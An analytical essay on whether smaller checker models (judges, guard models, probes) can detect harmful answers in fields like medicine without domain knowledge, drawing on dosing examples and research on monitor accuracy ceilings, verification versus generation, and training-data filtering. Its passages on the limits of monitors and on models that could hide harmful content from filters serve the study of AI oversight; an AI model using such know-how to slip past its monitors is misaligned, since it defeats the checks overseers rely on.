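# Can a weaker language model recognise harm in a field it does not understand?

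## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to write text of its own. People now ask such models about medicine, law, chemistry and most other specialist fields, and some of the answers can hurt someone. Developers therefore often run a second model to read the requests and answers and pick out the harmful ones. This checker is usually much smaller than the first model and knows less about the specialist fields. Researchers disagree about how much that matters. Some argue that telling a dangerous answer from a safe one takes the same knowledge as writing the safe one, so a checker cannot be much weaker than the model it checks. This argument also has a formal version. Others argue that a checker can recognise a dangerous answer with much less knowledge than it would need to write a safe one.

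### Two prescriptions

Methotrexate is a drug for rheumatoid arthritis, psoriasis and some cancers. Arthritis patients take it once a week. PSQH's *Call to Action*, an article on accidental overdoses, gives 7.5 mg a week as an example of a low dose, and *Harm and death associated with methotrexate errors* puts the top of the range at about 25 mg. A patient who takes the weekly dose every day takes seven times the intended amount, which can be fatal. *Methotrexate once-weekly for autoimmune diseases*, from the British medicines regulator (MHRA, 2020), counts 11 reports of serious toxicity from accidental daily dosing between January 2006 and July 2020. An earlier study by the non-profit Institute for Safe Medication Practices found 25 deaths and 48 other serious outcomes from methotrexate errors over four years, many of them due to daily dosing.

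Suppose a woman with arthritis asks a chatbot how to take her tablets, and it answers "10 mg by mouth, daily". The answer looks normal. Relatively few medicines are taken weekly, as PSQH points out, so a reader expects "daily".

Atropine is the opposite case. Doctors typically give 0.4 to 0.6 mg before an anaesthetic, according to *Bioorganic Chemistry, Toxinology, and Pharmaceutical Uses of Datura Metabolites and Derivatives*. They also use it to treat poisoning by organophosphates, pesticides that cause heavy sweating and fill the airways with fluid. In *Early management after self-poisoning with an organophosphorus or carbamate pesticide*, Eddleston, Dawson and colleagues (2004) tell junior doctors to start an unconscious patient on 1.8 to 3 mg, check again after three to five minutes, and double the dose each time the patient does not respond. Starting at 3 mg and doubling every five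 minutes brings the total to 93 mg in 20 minutes. Repeating the 3 mg dose every five minutes would take two and a half hours to reach that total, and according to the protocol, severely ill patients will have died by then. Khonje, Hart and colleagues (2023), in an abstract for the *42nd International Symposium on Intensive Care & Emergency Medicine*, reviewed the charts of 134 patients in Johannesburg and found that those on a breathing tube had needed a median of 140 mg, more than two hundred times the dose given before an anaesthetic.

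A checking model that has none of these facts, and only a general sense of how prescriptions read, can check whether the wording is ordinary and whether the numbers are large. On both tests, it would wrongly pass the methotrexate answer and wrongly flag the atropine answer. Making the model more cautious does not help, because the atropine answer looks more suspicious than the methotrexate answer. Any threshold strict enough to catch the methotrexate error would also flag the correct treatment for poisoning.

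The pair is a thought experiment, but real systems have made both kinds of mistake. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4.7, a large Anthropic model, received the notes of a new patient with rheumatoid arthritis. Her old records gave no schedule for methotrexate, and she asked for 10 mg daily "as printed on her pill bottle". The model recommended the refill, which comes to 70 mg a week, nearly three times the usual maximum. The case illustrates a method for reviewing errors and gives no error rate. It also shows that ignorance is not the only cause of such mistakes, since a model of that size could very likely have stated the drug's weekly schedule if asked directly.

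Models that assess other models' answers also miss wrong doses. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single errors in medical answers and had language models score them against checklists. Dosage errors were among the least well detected, and in one example a hundredfold overdose left the score unchanged. Much of the problem lay in the checklists, which had no items for doses their writers hadn't foreseen.

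In the other direction, *MAM-AI* (2026), which covers a medical assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, reports that the checking model marked standard first aid for choking as dangerous. A second model judged this to be a mistake, and the author says they lack the clinical expertise to confirm that. *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (2025) describes a system that mistook a change of prescription for a double dose. It added together two venlafaxine prescriptions in a pregnant woman's record, got a total of 525 mg a day and advised stopping both.

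Catching the methotrexate error arguably takes very little medical knowledge. Mui and colleagues propose a fixed software check on how often the patient is to take the drug, which requires no other knowledge of arthritis. But some cancer regimens do use methotrexate daily, as both the MHRA and the European Medicines Agency state, so the check must also take the diagnosis into account. Checking an atropine dose takes more knowledge. A large dose is right only while the patient's lungs are wet, and *From Cholinergic Crisis to Anticholinergic Delirium* describes a patient who became delirious on the antidote. Doctors also follow different schedules, and *Therapeutic Interventions in Organophosphate Poisoning* finds no universally accepted international guideline. The two views disagree about how many such facts a checker needs and whether they add up to a doctor's knowledge.

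### The models that do the checking

*Safety judgement* means deciding whether a request or an answer is harmful. It differs from behaving safely. A model that refuses every question about poisons may still be unable to tell a correct antidote dose from a lethal one, and a model that answers every question may be very good at telling which of other models' answers are harmful. *Domain competence* means the knowledge and skill needed to answer correctly in a specialist field.

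A *judge* is a model asked to assess another model's output. The developer writes a prompt containing the answer and the criteria, and the judge returns a score, a preference between two answers, or a label such as "unsafe". Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, found 134 healthcare studies that used judges, most often models from OpenAI. Some of those studies also gave the judge clinical guidelines or drug references. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, showed a judge two answers to the same question and counted the one it gave the higher probability as its choice. They also tried telling the judge to act as an expert, which changes its role but adds no facts.

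Developers train a *guard model* for the narrower job of labelling requests or answers as safe or unsafe. It is usually much smaller than the model it protects. In a running service, it reads the user's request before the main model does, or the main model's answer before the user does, and the surrounding software blocks whatever it labels unsafe. It therefore has to keep up with live traffic, whereas judges mostly work on collections of answers after the event, when a delay matters little.

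A *guide* is a small model, already trained to behave well, that changes a larger model's output as the larger model writes it, rather than giving a verdict on it. For instance, it can shift the probabilities from which the larger model picks its next word.

Finally, a *probe* is a small classifier that reads a larger model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes a text. A probe has almost no knowledge of its own. If it works in a specialist field, it does so by using information the larger model has already computed, so it is hard to say how much knowledge this kind of checker has.

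### Wrong answers, right answers and sensitive topics

*Advice harm* happens to someone who relies on a wrong or incomplete answer. The methotrexate patient is one example. Another is a householder who follows faulty instructions for fitting a lock and leaves the back door easy to force. *Misuse harm* happens when someone uses a correct answer to hurt others, as a burglar might use accurate instructions for opening that lock without a key.

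Accuracy has opposite effects in these two cases. Correcting the fitting instructions removes the danger to the householder, while correcting a muddled account of lock-picking creates a danger. To recognise advice harm, a judge therefore has to find out whether the answer is true, and general good sense is not enough to work out, for example, what dose of a drug is too high. A judge can recognise some misuse harm without knowing whether the answer would work, because the request often reveals its purpose ("my neighbour's door", "without anyone noticing"). It can also flag anything that looks like instructions, but it will then stop useless instructions as well as useful ones, and locksmiths' questions as well as burglars'. Evidence that weak models do well on one kind of harm may therefore be a poor guide to how they do on the other.

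A test of harm recognition can measure two different abilities. *Topic recognition* is telling that a text belongs to a sensitive field, and *in-domain judgement* is telling harmful from harmless texts within that field. Almost any model can identify a guide to picking wild mushrooms as a text about foraging, and a list of keywords could do nearly as well. But recognising that the mushroom in the third paragraph is the poisonous lookalike of the one in the heading requires knowledge of mushrooms. A model that flags every mention of mushrooms gets full marks on a test that mixes dangerous foraging advice with cake recipes and travel tips, but does no better than chance if the harmless texts are sound foraging advice. A high score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing where the harmless texts came from.

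### Counting the mistakes

A *miss*, or false negative, is a harmful item that the judge passes. A *false flag*, or false positive, is a harmless item that the judge marks as harmful. Suppose three judges each read the same 1,000 answers, 50 of which are harmful.

| Judge | Harmful, caught | Harmful, passed (misses) | Harmless, passed | Harmless, flagged (false flags) | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
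|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 0 | 50 | 950 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
| Flags everything | 50 | 0 | 0 | 950 | 5% | 50% |
| Reads the answers | 40 | 10 | 855 | 95 | 89.5% | 85% |

Plain accuracy ranks the judge that flags nothing first, because harmful answers are rare. *Balanced accuracy* is the average of the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed. For the third judge these are 80% and 90%, which gives 85%. Both judges that ignore the content of the answers score 50%, the level of chance. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend the measure for choosing judges because accuracy and precision (the share of flags that are right) both change with how rare harmful items are, even when the judge stays the same.

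This matters when a developer uses a judge to compare two chatbots. Let *p* be the share of a chatbot's answers that are harmful, *c* the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and *f* the share of harmless answers that it flags. The judge then flags a share *pc* + (1 − *p*)*f* of all answers, which equals *f* + *p*(*c* − *f*). The gap between two chatbots' flag rates is therefore the true gap in harm multiplied by (*c* − *f*), and it is zero when *c* equals *f*. Statisticians call this factor Youden's J, and balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2. The third judge has a J of 0.7, so if one chatbot is harmful 5% of the time and another 10%, it flags 13.5% and 17% of their answers. The true gap of 5 points shrinks to 3.5, but the judge still ranks the chatbots correctly.

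The calculation assumes that *c* and *f* are the same for both chatbots, which is doubtful when the judge is weak. If the more knowledgeable chatbot makes subtler errors, the judge catches a smaller share of them, and the chatbot looks safer than it is. Balanced accuracy also doesn't distinguish missed harm from false alarms. A judge that catches every harmful answer but flags half the harmless ones scores 75%, as does a judge that gets three quarters of each right, but a hospital would be unlikely to treat them as equivalent.

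### What "weaker" can mean

A model can be weaker because it has fewer parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), because it had less training, or because it has less knowledge of one field. These weaknesses tend to occur together in general-purpose models, since larger models are usually trained on more text and retain more of it.

General ability and knowledge of a field can easily differ within one model, though. Training a modest model on one field can raise its knowledge of that field without changing its other abilities. In *Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies*, Pais, Liu and colleagues (2024) took what they describe as a first-generation language model and trained it further on 1,000 expert-annotated prescription directions, so that it could pick out the dose and the frequency. Specialist training does not always make up for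 size. *Structuring medication signeturs as a language regression task* tested how well models work out a daily dose from a prescription's wording. The general model GPT-4 did far better than two small models with biomedical training, although one of the two gave a usable result at a fraction of the cost. Both tasks involved reading doses, not judging harm, and all the models are now old, so the results illustrate the distinction but do not establish anything about models used as checkers. A developer can also remove a single field from a large model's training text, which produces a model that is strong in general but ignorant of that field.

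These senses lead to different questions. One is whether a small model can judge harm, which is a question about cost. The other is whether a model that knows no chemistry can judge harm in chemistry, which is a question about what safety judgement consists of. Comparing a small model with a large one is not enough to answer the second question, because the two models differ in general reasoning as well as in knowledge of chemistry.

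A model can also be given the knowledge it lacks. Farrow and colleagues gave 490 pairs of correct and false medical answers to three judge models of increasing size and capability. When the judges used the same general checklist for every question, they differed considerably in how well they told correct answers from false ones. Checklists that named the facts to expect in each answer narrowed the gap, although even the best combination of judge and checklist failed on some of the harder pairs. These specific checklists were written with access to the reference knowledge behind the correct answers, so the method still needs a source of medical knowledge.

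The question matters in practice mostly because of money and delay. A checker that reads every request and answer makes each exchange more expensive, and one as large as the main model would add a lot of cost and keep the user waiting. Human experts are slower and more expensive still. Using the main model to check itself avoids building a second one, but Li and colleagues warn that judges may share the failings of the models they assess. A model that wrongly treats methotrexate as a daily drug will approve its own mistake. Developers would therefore like a small, cheap checker that works on a model with far more knowledge, and that they can keep using when a more knowledgeable version of the main model arrives.

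## The theoretical argument for coupling and the replies to it

The argument that safety judgement depends on domain competence has three steps:

1. Whether an answer is harmful can turn on a fact about the field, such as how often patients take a drug.
2. A judge without that fact cannot tell the harmful version of the answer from the harmless one.
3. Its verdict on the answer is therefore a guess.

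"Guessing" here means giving a verdict that does not depend on whether the answer is harmful. A judge that approves every prescription it cannot assess is guessing, however consistent and confident it seems.

The methotrexate case shows that whether an answer is harmful can depend on a specialist fact. *ExpGuard* (2026) presents a test of guard models in specialised fields. It describes how generalist judges often overlook risks hidden in technical jargon, and notes that human annotators without the right expertise also struggle with such material. But many harmful answers don't depend on any specialist fact, and the argument does not apply to them.

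When two versions of a text differ only in a detail, such as "10 mg weekly" and "10 mg daily", it is close to a truism that a judge lacking the relevant fact cannot tell which is harmful. Real texts usually differ in other ways, such as tone or the user's stated purpose, and a judge may pick up on those. *Trust but Verify* (2026) has some evidence on how models judge answers when they lack knowledge. In its method, one model defends an answer over several rounds while another challenges it and then accepts or rejects the answer. The challenger did well on chemistry and physics questions from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder collection from specialists in many fields, its accuracy fell to near chance. *Trust but Verify* attributes the drop to missing domain knowledge. That is plausible, but the harder questions also take more reasoning, and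 both sets test whether an answer is correct, not whether it is harmful.

Even if every step holds, the argument shows only that a judge needs to know the fact that decides each case. The strong form of coupling also requires that knowing the deciding facts for all the answers a judge will see amounts to having roughly the competence of the model it checks. Whether this is true depends on the answers, so no general argument can settle it.

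### What partial knowledge costs

The following example is made up for illustration and comes from no published study. A judge knows the deciding fact for a share *k* of items and judges those correctly. It flags each of the others with probability *f*, whether or not the item is harmful. It then catches *k* + (1 − *k*)*f* of the harmful items and wrongly flags (1 − *k*)*f* of the harmless ones. Averaging the share of harmful items caught and the share of harmless items passed gives

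balanced accuracy = ½[*k* + (1 − *k*)*f* + 1 − (1 − *k*)*f*] = (1 + *k*)/2.

The flagging rate *f* cancels out. Suppose the judge is given 1,000 answers, 100 of them dangerous, and *k* is 0.6. It has the deciding fact for 60 dangerous answers and 540 harmless ones, and its verdicts on the remaining 40 dangerous and 360 harmless answers are guesses.

| Flagging rate *f* on unknown items | Misses | False flags | Balanced accuracy |
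|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 0 | 80% |
| 0.5 | 20 | 180 | 80% |
| 1 | 0 | 360 | 80% |

Each miss avoided adds nine false flags, because there are nine harmless answers for every dangerous one. If only one answer in 1,000 were dangerous, it would add 999. A developer can choose *f* according to which mistake is worse, but only more knowledge reduces both. The gap in harm that a judge measures between two chatbots is the true gap multiplied by Youden's J, which equals *k* here.

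The example assumes that the judge's guesses are unrelated to harm, but clues in the wording can make them better or worse than chance. If the judge flags a share *h* of the harmful items it doesn't understand and a share *g* of the harmless ones, balanced accuracy becomes (1 + *k* + (1 − *k*)(*h* − *g*))/2. With *k* still at 0.6, clues that lead it to flag 70% of the harmful items it doesn't understand and 20% of the harmless ones raise the score to 90%. Clues can also mislead the judge, as with methotrexate and atropine. If the two percentages are swapped, the score falls to 70%.

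### How much of a shortfall is ignorance

A judge may also fail for reasons other than ignorance. Xu (2026), in *The Oversight Gap*, separates the causes, starting from a ceiling on what any monitor (a judge that approves or blocks a system's output) can achieve by reading one text at a time. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of the texts that arise when nothing is wrong, and P₁ the distribution when something is. The *total variation distance* between them, TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For every monitor,

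balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½TV.

In the proof, A is the set of texts that the monitor approves. The monitor passes a share P₀(A) of the clean texts and catches a share 1 − P₁(A) of the bad ones. The average of these two shares is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)], and the difference in brackets cannot exceed TV, by definition. A monitor reaches the ceiling by approving exactly those texts that are more probable under P₀ than under P₁. Xu notes that the inequality is a classical result and claims novelty only for how the paper uses it.

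The ceiling holds for a monitor of any ability, so a monitor with limited knowledge may have a lower one. Let TV_K be the largest difference that monitors with a given stock of knowledge can exploit. The shortfall from a perfect score then has three parts:

- irreducible: ½ − ½TV
- knowledge: ½(TV − TV_K)
- utilisation: ½ + ½TV_K − balanced accuracy

The irreducible part is the error that remains because the text does not settle the matter. An answer recommending daily methotrexate with no diagnosis could be a fatal mistake in arthritis or correct treatment for some cancers, and a professor of medicine could not tell which from the text. The knowledge part is the error a better-informed monitor would avoid. The utilisation part is the error this monitor could have avoided by using what it already knew. In the made-up example, the text always settles the matter, so TV is 1, and TV_K is *k*.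 The judge also makes full use of its knowledge, so the whole 20-point shortfall belongs to the knowledge part. A judge's low score supports the coupling argument only to the extent that it comes from the knowledge part.

Xu also ran an experiment in which the parts can be told apart. A customer of an online service asks for a stored detail, the assistant states a value, and the monitor must decide whether that value belongs to another customer. The experiment used 40 kinds of detail, each with four interchangeable values. In the hardest version, a fair coin decided which of two values from the same list belonged to the customer, so leaks looked exactly like correct answers and TV was 0. In the easiest version, the leaked value came from a different kind of field, so a customer asking for a delivery address might be told "O+", a blood group. TV was 1, and a 20-line program scored 100% by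 checking whether the value was in the list for the requested field.

Nine language models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, averaged 60.9% on the easiest version, and the best reached 70%. All of them presumably knew that a blood group is not an address, so Xu attributes the whole shortfall to utilisation. Adding an instruction to check whether the value was of the right kind for the field raised the average of seven models from 58.9% to 83.8%, closing 61% of the gap. The same instruction made no difference in the hardest version, where the ceiling allowed no improvement. Xu also ran a control in which ignorance was the only obstacle. The leaked value was one the software had picked in advance from the correct list. The models had no way of knowing which value that was, and they scored 49.8%.

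So a judge can do badly on a task even when it knows the deciding fact, and a better instruction can recover much of the loss. Xu detected no tendency for more capable models to do better (the rank correlation was 0.15) but acknowledges that only large effects can be detected with nine models. The task also needs almost no specialist knowledge, and the models had all the relevant knowledge on the main test, so we cannot conclude from it that a model ignorant of chemistry would judge chemistry well. Sixteen points of the gap remained unexplained after the extra instruction, and greater capability may still account for some of them.

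### A formal claim that judgement needs intelligence

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, make the strongest theoretical claim for coupling. They prove, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that there can be language models whose harmful prompts look innocent to any filter that runs much faster than the model. They prove a related result for filters that read the model's answers. They conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that an aligned system's intelligence cannot be separated from its judgement.

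Ball and colleagues built the artificial models in their proofs to hide harmful content, and they accept that the behaviour of the model in their main theorem may be contrived. The theorems therefore rule out a filter that is guaranteed to work on every possible model, but they do not show that filters fail on ordinary models. Ball and colleagues defend their approach by noting that cryptographers have often seen contrived weaknesses turn into real attacks, such as the theft of more than $60 million through Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

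The proofs also have less to do with domain competence than the title suggests. In the result on prompts, the filter lacks computing time, and teaching it chemistry would not help. The result on answers holds even for a filter that runs for longer than the model, so it hardly supports making the checker as capable as the model it checks.

### Checking can be easier than answering

People can often check work that they could not have done themselves. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike presents the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation, and gives the example of software bugs. A subtle bug in a large program is hard to find, but a person can confirm it far more easily if a second model points to a suspicious line.

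Computer scientists have made this idea precise for certain puzzles. Checking a completed sudoku takes moments, but solving one may take much longer. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) notes that anyone with a checker also has a solver in principle, because they can test candidate answers until one passes. The gap between checking and solving is therefore the computation needed for the search.

This weakens the reply when harm depends on a fact, because there may be few possible answers to search through. If the options for methotrexate are daily, weekly and monthly doses, a judge that could reliably recognise the right schedule could find it by checking all three, so recognising it is nearly the same as knowing it. The reply still has some force for quantities, because a judge can know that 70 mg a week is far too much without knowing what dose a particular patient should have.

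Checking can even be harder than answering. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) explains that when a question has only one correct answer, a model that can produce it can check any other answer by comparison. When many answers are correct, producing one gets easier, but a checker still has to tell right answers from wrong ones in borderline cases. For example, it is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but no general method can tell whether an arbitrary program will stop. Medical advice may often be similar, because a model can write a safe answer by recommending the most common treatment, while its judge has to assess whatever treatment the answer recommends, including ones that doctors rarely use.

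A theorem also supports the reply. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves that learning to verify does not require learning to generate. A language model can learn to score correct solutions above incorrect ones by a fixed margin while its probability of writing a correct solution grows by no more than a constant factor, so a probability that starts close to zero can stay there. The paper's test case is the Hamiltonian cycle, a route that visits every point of a network once and returns to the start. Anyone with a map of the network can check such a route, without the outside knowledge needed to check a prescription.

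In mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) had three models check their own solutions to very hard problems step by step. Each model's rate of agreement with human annotators was higher than the share of its steps that were correct, and the paper suggests that verifiers may not need to be as powerful as the models they check. This is a low bar, though, because a model that approved every step would agree with the annotators exactly as often as its steps were correct. A small margin above that rate shows little more than that the model did not approve every step.

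*Mind the Gap* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested factual questions directly. Each model, all of them now old, wrote 128 answers to a question and scored them, and the researchers measured how much accuracy rose when they kept only the high-scoring answers. On trivia questions, the largest model in one family, with 72 billion parameters, answered 41% correctly, and filtering added less than one percentage point. The smaller models gained as little. On small sudoku puzzles, which can be checked using only the rules, the 72-billion-parameter model gained 17 points from a starting accuracy of 9%, but the smaller ones gained essentially nothing. Checking can evidently require reasoning that a small model lacks, even when it requires no specialist knowledge. When one model checked another's answers, the benefit grew with the checker's ability and shrank as the model writing the answers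 improved, because a better writer's mistakes are harder to spot.

More recent results on facts favour the reply. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, for instance that a substance called Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari, and tested them throughout training. The models consistently learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it, and for a time they recognised it well while almost never producing it. GPT-5.4 showed the same pattern with the final scores of real basketball games from around 2013, where it could check noticeably more than it could answer. It gave the right score half the time, but when it had to check a score, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. That is a balanced accuracy of 84%, which would correspond to a *k* of 0.68 in the made-up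 example.

The advantage has limits that matter for a safety judge. The models could neither produce nor check facts that were too rare in the training data. They were also worse at rejecting plausible errors. When asked which song held a given chart position in a given week, they were more likely to accept the song from the week before or after than another song from the top ten. When Davidson and colleagues changed an invented fact and continued training, the models gave the new answer but still accepted the old one. A safety judge that did the same might keep approving a dose after doctors had abandoned it. Smaller versions of the commercial models also lost more of their ability to reject false statements than of their ability to accept true ones, which in a safety judge means more missed harm.

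The two studies may disagree partly because of whose mistakes the models had to catch. In Song and colleagues' trivia test, the models checked their own answers, so the errors were ones they already found likely. Davidson and colleagues gave the models false statements that the models had not produced. A separate guard model is closer to the second case, although a strong medical model's errors would probably be more convincing than a wrong basketball score. I expect a judge to need somewhat less factual knowledge than a model that answers the questions, but still a good deal.

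### Recognising the topic

A judge can sometimes block a whole subject without knowing the fact that decides whether a particular request is harmful. If someone asks a cookery assistant about nerve agents, the assistant's guard model can stop the exchange without knowing any chemistry. This approach is particularly suited to preventing misuse, where a developer may be willing to refuse harmless questions along with harmful ones. Experiments that remove a field from a model's training text can test how well the model recognises a topic it knows little about.

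The method doesn't work when the service is meant to answer questions in that field. A medical assistant cannot refuse all medical questions, and a judge that flags answers by topic will flag harmful and harmless medical answers at the same rate, so *h* equals *g* and the judge's score stays at (1 + *k*)/2.

Signs of the user's purpose are more useful, because they can separate harmful requests from harmless ones in the same field. But a careful wrongdoer hides their purpose, so these signs are weakest in the requests that a developer most wants to stop. Jargon can also hide the topic, in which case a judge needs some of the field's vocabulary even to notice that the subject is sensitive.

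### Putting the knowledge in writing

A judge can also read the deciding fact in its prompt. On this reply, the verdict still depends on the fact, but the judge does not have to know it beforehand. Specific checklists worked this way in the study by Farrow and colleagues, narrowing the gap between weaker and stronger judges.

A model sometimes needs an instruction on how to use a fact as well as the fact itself. In the hardest version of Xu's test, models could not detect leaks without the customer's true stored value. Six models received that value and still averaged only 68.2%, with one scoring 49%. When Xu added a rule telling them to compare the two values and block the answer if they differed, all six scored 100%.

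Most written policies require some interpretation, unlike a comparison of two values. Rhodes (2026), in *Not Self-Decidable*, gives the example of a firm that must disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. A program can count the days, but someone has to judge whether a conflict is material. Rhodes had four models sort 832 such conditions into those that a fixed check can settle and those that need judgement. On clear cases the models agreed almost perfectly, with kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, between 0.92 and 0.99. On text from the EU AI Act and an American financial regulator, kappa fell to between 0.20 and 0.50. Longer instructions with worked examples made the models agree more often, but their accuracy was 57.7%, compared with 88.8% without them. The accuracy figures deserve some caution because a language model supplied the "correct" labels for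 the real rules. The models were also classifying rules, which is quite different from judging harm.

The same difference exists in medicine. A judge can apply "No more than 25 mg of methotrexate a week for arthritis" with little more than multiplication, but to apply "Repeat the atropine until the lungs are clear" it must work out from the notes whether the lungs are clear. Someone with medical knowledge must also write the policy and keep it up to date, and the policy will cover only the cases that person thought of. The reply is therefore strongest where a case depends on a few facts that rarely change.

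### Flagging whatever is unfamiliar

A cautious judge could flag everything it does not understand. In the made-up example, this sets *f* to 1, which removes all 40 misses and adds 360 false flags. That may be reasonable if a single miss could kill many people, but in a medical service it would block 40% of the good answers. The developer could send all 460 flagged answers to a reviewer, but the reviewer would need the knowledge that the judge lacks.

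A milder option is for the judge to send the answer back and ask for a clearer one. This helps when the answer is hard to judge because of its wording or a long chain of reasoning, but not when the clearer version relies on the same wrong fact.

Either way, the judge has to notice that it doesn't understand, and nothing about "10 mg by mouth, daily" looks unfamiliar. Models seem to be poor at this. Xu offered them the verdict "cannot verify" on cases that no monitor could have decided, and they chose it 12.6% of the time on average. Otherwise they mostly guessed, and their guesses leaned in different directions. Llama-3.1-8B approved 98% of the leaks, while Claude Sonnet 4 blocked 81% of the clean sessions. Davidson and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 Nano, a very small model, declined most questions about poorly covered facts when it had to produce the answer, but was less cautious when it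 had to check one. In the study by Rhodes, all four models tended to classify conditions in an AI agent's rules as mechanical when the conditions needed judgement, so a system relying on these models would not have passed those conditions on to a judge.

If a judge notices its ignorance in only half the cases and passes the rest, it produces 20 misses and 180 false flags, as shown in the middle row of the table.

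### Weak judges as measuring instruments

Developers also use judges to estimate how often a new model gives bad answers, and there is a proven limit on what a weak judge can contribute to this estimate. In *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (ICLR 2025), Dorner, Nastl and Hardt consider a developer who has expert labels for a small sample of answers and a judge's labels for a much larger one. The developer averages the judge's labels over the large sample, uses the small sample to measure the judge's average error, and subtracts that error to get an unbiased estimate of the model's true score.

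How much this helps depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's labels and the true ones. Dorner and colleagues prove that, when each label is a simple yes or no, using the judge can cut the number of expert labels needed by a factor of at most 1/(1 − ρ²). They also show that if the judge is right at least half the time, but no more often than the evaluated model succeeds at its own task, ρ² is at most one half and the factor is at most two. A developer who would need 1,000 expert labels without a judge still needs at least 500 with one, however many labels the judge produces. In their experiments with yes-or-no labels, the possible saving exceeded this limit only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama-2-7B.

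Without the correction, a weak judge can even rank models in the wrong order. Suppose several models answer yes-or-no questions, and each correctly answers every question the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. Each of those additional correct answers contradicts the judge, so the best model receives the lowest score.

Dorner and colleagues concentrate on tasks where judging is about as hard as answering, and they note that larger savings are possible where judging is much easier. Their theorem does not show that judging is as hard as answering, and its limit does not apply in a field where a weak judge agrees with experts more often than the strong model succeeds.

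It also concerns averages, and sets no limit on how many individual harmful answers a judge can catch. In the earlier example, a judge caught 40 of the 50 harmful answers among 1,000 and wrongly flagged 95 harmless ones. Its accuracy (89.5%) was lower than the share of answers that were safe (95%), so the limit applies. The correlation gives a ρ² of about 0.2, which means the judge saves the developer at most a fifth of the expert labels. Used as a filter, it would still stop four in five of the harmful answers.

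## Training experiments that remove knowledge

The most direct way to test whether safety judgement needs knowledge of a field is to train two models identically, except that one model's training text omits the field, and compare how well they recognise harm in that field. If the coupling argument is right, the model trained without the field should lack both competence and safety judgement in it. Training each model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have mostly run these experiments on models that are small by current standards.

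### Taking medicine out of the training text

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, looked for a way to keep dangerous abilities, such as making biological weapons, out of language models. They could not train models large enough to show such abilities, so they used medical knowledge as a stand-in. They removed medical content from a collection of educational web pages and trained models with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters on the rest. They tried to leave the models' knowledge of biology, a neighbouring field, intact.

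The usual method is *document filtering*. A classifier labels each document as medical or not, and the developer removes the medical ones. This removes a lot of non-medical text and leaves some medical text in. The classifier flagged 18% of the documents, and about half of the text in those was not medical. Only around 23% of all documents contained no medical words, so most of the unflagged documents still contained some.

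*Token filtering* works on single tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose a news article contains the sentence "The mayor, who takes methotrexate for arthritis, opened the bridge." Document filtering keeps or drops the whole article. Token filtering keeps the article and filters only the words "takes methotrexate for arthritis", in one of two ways. With *loss masking*, the model still reads those words as context but is not trained to predict them. With *removal*, a blank placeholder replaces each of their tokens, so the model never sees them.

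The filtered models had very little medical knowledge. The largest model trained with removal predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computation. The largest model trained with document filtering matched an unfiltered model trained with about one thirtieth. On two sets of medical exam questions, the filtered models scored close to chance, while their scores in unrelated subjects did not drop much. Rathi and Radford also had the largest models write free-form answers to common health questions, and used Claude Sonnet 4 to judge them. Token filtering made correct answers rarer by a factor of ten according to one part of the paper, and up to twenty according to another. When asked how adults usually get botulism, a form of food poisoning, the model trained with loss masking listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes.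 When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, it answered that both involve temperatures below 0°C.

The filtered models' ignorance was also hard to undo. Some methods instead train a finished model to suppress a field, but the knowledge often returns after a little further training, so it may have been there all along. Rathi and Radford compared their filtered models with models suppressed by one such method, RMU. At the largest size, the filtered model needed about 13 times as much medical text as the RMU model to get back to normal. Hidden medical knowledge is therefore unlikely to explain anything the filtered models could still recognise.

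The models still knew something about medicine, though. The classifier that chose the tokens disagreed with its reference labels about 11% of the time. Rathi and Radford also defined medicine narrowly, leaving out psychiatry, public health, epidemiology and pregnancy. The models could still read about epidemics and hospitals, which probably helped them recognise medical texts.

### Recognising a field the model never learned

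To test recognition, Rathi and Radford trained a probe on each model's activations to classify tokens as medical or non-medical. Each probe learned from about two million labelled tokens and was then tested on new ones. Probes on the filtered models did "only marginally worse" than those on the unfiltered models. The small models trained with token filtering were furthest behind, and the gap closed as the models grew. So a model that attributes botulism to social media can still represent "botulism" as a medical word.

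Rathi and Radford suggest that the models were separating words they had trained on from words they had not. On this explanation, the probe uses the gap in the model's knowledge to detect medical text. Such text is unfamiliar to a model that has not trained on medicine, and the probe only has to learn that this kind of unfamiliarity means "medical".

A naturally weak model may not have this advantage. It has patchy knowledge of medicine from training on a fair amount of medical text, so phrases such as "10 mg by mouth, daily" look familiar even when it doesn't understand them. The filtered models show that a model can recognise a field without knowledge of it, but they may do so more easily than a model that knows a little medicine.

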